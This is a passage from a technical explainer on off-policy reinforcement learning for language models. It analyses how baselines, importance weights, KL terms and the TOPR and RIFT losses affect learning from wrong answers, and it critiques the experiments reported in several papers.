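The softmax contributes a factor of p that cancels the 1/p in the derivative of log p. At p = 0.001, the derivative with respect to the probability is 1,000, but the derivative with respect to the logit is only 0.999.

The push on the logit therefore never exceeds 1, but it also doesn't fade as the token becomes less likely. The upward push on a correct token is also 1 − p, which shrinks as p approaches 1. As training goes on, the correct tokens the model has learned contribute less to each update, while the wrong tokens it has already suppressed still contribute at full strength. *ASymPO* (2026) describes a related imbalance. The advantages in a group of responses sum to zero, but they multiply log-probabilities of different sizes, so either the correct or the wrong answers can dominate the loss. For example, if tokens have a typical probability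 of 0.9 in correct answers and 0.6 in wrong ones, weights of 1 and −1 give pushes of size 0.1 and 0.4.

If every response had its own logit, lowering the logit of a indefinitely would do no harm, because the probability of a would just approach zero. In a network, the same parameters produce all the logits, so continually lowering one also changes the others. This is a more likely cause of the collapse than an exploding derivative.

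Sampling from the current model avoids the problem. The model produces a response with probability p a fraction p of the time, so the average push on its logit is p(1 − p), which fades as p approaches zero. In a fixed dataset, a failed response appears equally often no matter how unlikely it has become, so the push does not fade.

### Where the freed probability goes

A gradient step that lowers one token's logit raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. Suppose a wrong token has probability 0.50 and three alternatives have 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. A step of size 1 lowers the wrong token's logit by 0.50 and raises the others by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The new probabilities are 0.32, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.06. The leading alternative had 60% of the alternatives' combined probability, but it receives 76% of the probability the wrong token loses.

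Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule for a slightly different loss in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They conclude that penalizing failures refines a model's existing knowledge but teaches it little that is new. Penalizing an error works almost as well as demonstrating the answer if the model's next most likely answer is correct, but otherwise the model shifts to a different error.

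Training on successes and failures together changes the rest of the distribution less than training on successes alone does. A success with weight 1 lowers the logit of every response outside the batch, and a failure with weight −1 raises it by the same amount. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* gives this cancellation as one reason to include failures, because it concentrates the changes on responses in the data.

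### The baseline decides what counts as a failure

The sign of the weight r − V depends on both the response's reward and V. In the running example, response b has a reward of 1, so its weight is slightly negative at V = 1.1 and slightly positive at V = 0.9. When rewards are 0 or 1, setting V = 0 gives filtered imitation, and setting V = 1 trains on failures alone.

With fresh samples, the baseline has no effect on the expected gradient. On fixed data it does, because

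−(r − (V − δ)) log π = −(r − V) log π − δ log π

Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ times the ordinary SFT loss on every response, good or bad. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes this added term as a regularizer that trains the model to imitate the older policy. The term has the same effect as the KL penalty that Le Roux found when adding a constant to every reward.

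Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study signed weights with a lowered baseline and no importance weights. They argue that a model has less to learn from another model's failures, because it might never have made those mistakes itself. Their main theorem covers a single prompt, with exact averages and a separate logit for each response. Let V^μ be the average reward of the data, which is 1.1 in the example. If V is below V^μ, training converges to

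π\*(y) = max(0, μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ) / (V^μ − V)

where the constant τ makes the probabilities sum to one. The starting policy has no influence on the result.

| V | a | b | c | d | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1.81 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.45 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 2.81 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 3.27 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

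The rows for V = 0 and V = −1 match the earlier results for weighting by r and by r + 1. A higher baseline looks better throughout this table only because d happens to have the largest value of μ(y)(r(y) − V).

When V equals V^μ, training leaves only the response with the largest value of this product, so a common, fairly good response can displace a rare, excellent one. Suppose μ produces c 25% of the time and d 5%, with a and b unchanged. V^μ is then 1.0, and the products are 0.25 for c and 0.15 for d. Training with V = 1.0 leaves only c, and the mean reward is 2. With V = 0.5, the mean reward is 2.27 and d has a probability of 0.22, so later rounds can still sample it.

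When the baseline V exceeds V^μ, the result depends on the starting policy and can be worse than the data. In the original example, take V = 2 and a model that gives b a probability of 0.9. Response b is a failure at this baseline, yet training ends with the model always producing b, for a mean reward of 1. The negative weight on b lowers b's logit at a rate of 0.03, but the negative weight on a raises b's logit at a rate of 0.72, because the probability removed from a goes mostly to the model's most likely response.

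Arnal and colleagues describe a sudden collapse in the number of surviving responses at V^μ. In the small example, however, the responses drop out one at a time, and only d is left before V reaches V^μ. A second theorem covers repeated rounds of training, each run to convergence on samples from the previous round's policy. If V is below V^μ, every round raises the expected reward, and the policy quickly concentrates on responses that all have the same reward. That reward is the highest possible only if V is below a certain threshold, but a very low V slows learning. Arnal and colleagues recommend a conservative baseline, which should be lower the further training moves from the data.

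A lower baseline doesn't by itself make the loss bounded. At V = 0.5, response a still has a negative weight, so its logit keeps falling after the probabilities have settled. The theorem still holds because each response has a separate logit, but the falling logit may cause problems in a network.

Arnal and colleagues also trained Llama 8B and Qwen 3B models on reasoning tasks and report that the results support a small baseline. An independent test in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) gave mixed results. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base trained on somewhat outdated samples, asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% over seven math tests and GRPO averaged 46.4%. Asymmetric REINFORCE scored higher on tests including MATH-500 (79.2% vs. 70.2%), the grade-school word problems of GSM8K (85.8% vs. 80.4%) and a set of olympiad problems (43.8% vs. 40.4%). GRPO scored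 higher on AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (18.5% vs. 14.2% on the last).

### A KL penalty inside the weight

Another way to give the loss a lower limit is to subtract a KL term from the reward before computing the advantage. The weight is then

r − β log(π/π_ref) − (the average of the same quantity over μ)

At the KL-regularized optimum, r − β log(π/π_ref) equals β log Z for every response, so all the weights are zero. In the running example with β = 1 and μ as the reference model, response a starts with a weight of −1.1. When the policy matches the target, a has a probability of 0.05 and a weight of zero, so training no longer pushes its probability down.

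Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that these weights give the gradient of a variance divided by 2β, and a variance can't be negative. They also prove that an update on data from another policy can keep the best policy as a stationary point only if it uses a KL term with the right baseline, such as the group average, or importance weights for whole responses. GRPO-style averages without either don't meet this condition.

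Lowering the baseline by δ has a further justification in this KL-regularized version. The added imitation of μ is equivalent to assuming the worst reward model that still fits the data, which keeps the policy from relying on scores where data are sparse. As with χPO, the data then need to cover only the policy used for comparison. In theory, δ should shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, so with a large dataset the baseline should be only slightly below the average. Cao and colleagues also assume that each action fully determines the next state, which is true when a model writes a response alone but not when another speaker replies.

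### Capped importance weights on failures

The method in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, TOPR, restores the fading that fresh samples would provide. A success keeps its full weight r, while a failure gets

w = r · min(π(y|x)/μ(y|x), 1)

The ratio is 1 when training starts from μ, so every failure starts with full weight. If training lowers a failure's probability from 0.4 to 0.04, its weight falls to 0.1. The cap at 1 prevents a failure that has become more likely from dominating the batch.

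This weight is the gradient of an objective that uses log(π/μ) for successes and, below the cap, the ratio π/μ for failures. For positive rewards, the logarithm gives the lower bound on expected reward and lets the model learn quickly from successes it rarely produces. An importance weight would slow that learning, as dynamic fine-tuning does for unlikely tokens. For negative rewards, the logarithm gives an upper bound instead, so the ratio is the better choice for failures. The paper proves that TOPR's objective is bounded, and that giving failures any minimum weight above zero would make it unbounded again.

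The ratio is computed over the whole response, so small changes per token compound. If training lowers the log-probability of each token in a 200-token failed response by 0.02, the ratio drops to e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. TOPR therefore almost stops lowering the response's probability after a small change per token, which protects grammar and common phrases that also appear in good answers.

The main experiments trained Llama 3 8B on its own answers, sampling 16 per problem for GSM8K and 32 for MATH. Correct answers had a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, and training made one pass over the data without a KL penalty. Training with uncorrected signed weights improved accuracy on GSM8K at first, then collapsed until most outputs had no readable final answer. PPO soon stopped improving because most of its probability ratios had left the clipping range. DPO did better but stayed well below TOPR. Training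 on successes alone was stable but clearly worse than TOPR. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the starting model's accuracy.

Part of the gain comes from formatting. Of the four methods, only TOPR greatly reduced the share of answers missing the phrase the grader looks for. In a separate test, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to judge MATH solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy at judging rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, while unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. Using these verdicts to choose among 32 solutions gave 61.5% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for simple majority voting.

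Uncapped importance weights did as well as TOPR, which caps them, with the usual gradient clipping. With 60% failures and a clipping threshold 100 times higher, training with uncapped weights raised the model's share of bad solutions from 12% to 31%, while TOPR still improved on the starting model.

### A high baseline for TOPR and a low one without correction

TOPR's experiments also varied the baseline, this time as a way to rebalance the data. If a share p of the responses is correct, rewards are 1 or −1 and the baseline is c, then successes make up this share of the total weight:

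p(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p)c)

Accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH was highest when this share was about 10% to 20%. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, a share of 15% requires c = 0.7, which gives each correct answer a weight of 0.3 and each wrong answer a weight of −1.7.

Arnal and colleagues seem to advise the opposite, since c = 0.7 is far above the average reward of 0. Their theorem predicts that, without an importance weight, a baseline this high will make the policy collapse onto very few responses. But TOPR's weights on failures shrink as the model changes, so they can start out large. Whether a high or low baseline is better therefore depends on whether the loss includes an importance weight.

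Selecting the training data can achieve the same balance as changing the baseline, and it worked slightly better in these experiments. One version of TOPR samples 64 answers per problem, keeps only the first correct one and fills the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Over several rounds on GSM8K, this reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct answers were scarce. These experiments all used data generated by the model at the start of each round, so they don't test training on wrong answers from a very different source.

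### RIFT's linear term

RIFT keeps the logarithm for successes and replaces it with the probability itself for failures:

L = −E₊[r log π(y|x)] − E₋[r π(y|x)]

E₊ and E₋ are averages over the successes and failures. Since r is negative in the last term, lowering π lowers the loss, and the term can't go below zero. Liu and colleagues motivate this term with the approximation log u ≈ u − 1, which is accurate only near u = 1. Almost every long response has a probability near zero, where they acknowledge the approximation is poor.

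Importance weighting gives a better justification for RIFT's linear term. The expected reward from failures is E_μ[(π/μ)r], and leaving out 1/μ gives that term. RIFT and TOPR therefore have the same form. Both use a logarithm for successes, and for failures RIFT uses a probability while TOPR uses a probability ratio.

| Method | Weight on a success | Weight on a failure | Loss has a lower limit |
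|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered imitation | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Signed weights, no correction | 1 | −1 | No |
| Importance weights | π/μ | −π/μ | Yes |
| TOPR | 1 | −min(π/μ, 1) | Yes |
| RIFT | 1 | −0.2π | Yes |

The missing 1/μ greatly changes the weight of a whole response. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a joint probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. TOPR divides this by a similar number and starts with a weight of −1. RIFT starts with a weight of about −1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the failure contributes almost no gradient compared with the successes in its batch.

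RIFT's formula uses π(y|x), the probability of the complete response, and Liu and colleagues say the method treats each sample as a single unit. They describe no per-token or length-averaged version. Their proof that the loss bounds expected reward replaces 1/μ with 1/C, where C is the smallest probability of any response under μ. The bound holds, but with C = 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ it multiplies the loss by more than a billion, so it is useless as a guide to expected reward.

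A token-level version would work differently. The table gives the downward push on a single token's logit for three losses, each with a weight of 1. The last loss comes from unlikelihood training, an older method for making a model less likely to produce given text.

| Token probability p | log p | p | −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
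| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The linear loss pushes only weakly on tokens that are very likely or very unlikely, so applying RIFT's term to each token would give a useful signal, and its push would still fade as the token became unlikely. The unlikelihood loss also fades, but it pushes hardest on the tokens the model is most sure of. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that this loss makes gradients explode on confident tokens such as punctuation. As with RIFT's analysis, only the derivative with respect to the probability diverges, and the push on the logit is at most 1. Concern about these tokens is still reasonable, because punctuation and common words appear in both good and bad answers, and a strong push against them damages both.

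### RIFT's experiments

Liu and colleagues had the model they were about to train generate eight answers to each of 3,000 MATH problems and 4,000 NuminaMath problems. Correct answers received a reward of 1, and wrong answers received −0.2. The table gives average accuracy on seven math tests, with eight answers per test problem.

| Model and training problems | Before | Filtering | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
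| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 22.5 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 29.0 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 29.5 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 44.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 43.0 | 37.9 | 42.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 22.5 | 35.9 | 35.8 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 29.0 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 48.8 |

RIFT scores highest in every row, but the comparison with filtering has a serious flaw. Filtering used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, while RIFT and DPO used 2 × 10⁻⁶, and RIFT also ran on different training software. Filtering trained the DeepSeek model only on its own correct answers, yet lowered its score by five points, which suggests that the learning rate was too high. If RIFT's code follows the published formula, the failures contribute almost nothing, so RIFT is close to filtered imitation at the lower rate, and the table would mostly compare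 two learning rates.

The tests of the negative reward are consistent with this. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, rewards of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 for wrong answers gave averages of 37.5, 36.8 and 37.2 over three runs each, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.6. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, but the results would also be this close if the wrong answers hardly mattered. Running filtering at the lower rate, or RIFT with a negative reward of zero, would show whether they did.

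The RIFT paper attributes the method's lead over filtering to the share of problems that have both correct and wrong answers. On MATH, this share falls from 84.7% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 32.4% for Qwen3-1.7B, and the lead shrinks with it. Another experiment in the paper fits this explanation less well. Using four answers per problem instead of eight barely changes the share, yet accuracy drops from 37.5% to 31.6%. Each run makes three passes over its data, so eight answers also mean twice as many updates, which could account for the difference.

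RIFT's 11.4-point lead over filtering in the first row is much larger than its leads in the other Qwen rows, which are between 1.8 and 3.4 points. A later table reports the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts and gives RIFT a 19.1-point lead on the same model and data, but that lead is almost certainly the result of a copying error. The table's filtering row has exactly the same numbers as the average-accuracy row for Qwen3-1.7B.

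RIFT uses less memory than DPO because it needs no reference model. Training the smallest Qwen2.5 model with RIFT took 20.1 GB at peak, compared with 43.3 GB for DPO and 18.1 GB for filtering.

### Training on failures alone

Fresh samples make it possible to discard the correct answers instead of the wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 MATH problems, sampling eight new answers per problem in each round. They trained one version only on the wrong answers and another only on the correct ones. They measured pass@k, the share of test problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

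Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only by penalizing wrong answers raised pass@k at small k and kept it at or above the starting model's up to k = 256. Its pass@1 was comparable to that of PPO and GRPO. Reinforcing only correct answers also raised pass@1, but above k = 8 it did worse than no training because it quickly concentrated probability on a few solutions. Penalizing wrong answers left the model's outputs about as varied as before.

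Qwen3-4B can answer with or without first writing out long reasoning, and Zhu and colleagues trained it in the mode without reasoning. Training on failures alone raised pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO and 94.5% for the untrained model when it wrote out its reasoning. Training on successes alone didn't improve pass@1. This fits the rule for freed probability, since the model could already produce good solutions and training only had to make worse ones less likely.

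Zhu and colleagues then trained on successes and failures together, giving successes less weight, and report better pass@k overall than PPO or GRPO on three test sets. *AGPO* (2026) writes this objective as a signed weighted likelihood, with a weight of λ on correct answers and −1 on wrong ones. The emphasis on failures agrees with TOPR's finding that successes should make up only 10% to 20% of the weight, although TOPR reuses old samples. RIFT instead emphasizes successes, with a reward of 1 for successes and −0.2 for failures.

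*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on failures alone helps mainly in areas where the model is already strong, and fails on unfamiliar tasks where standard reinforcement learning can still succeed. Lowering the probability of a mistake raises the probability of the model's other outputs, which doesn't help if none of them are good. The paper also found that training on failures alone helped keep the model's outputs varied but didn't always raise accuracy.
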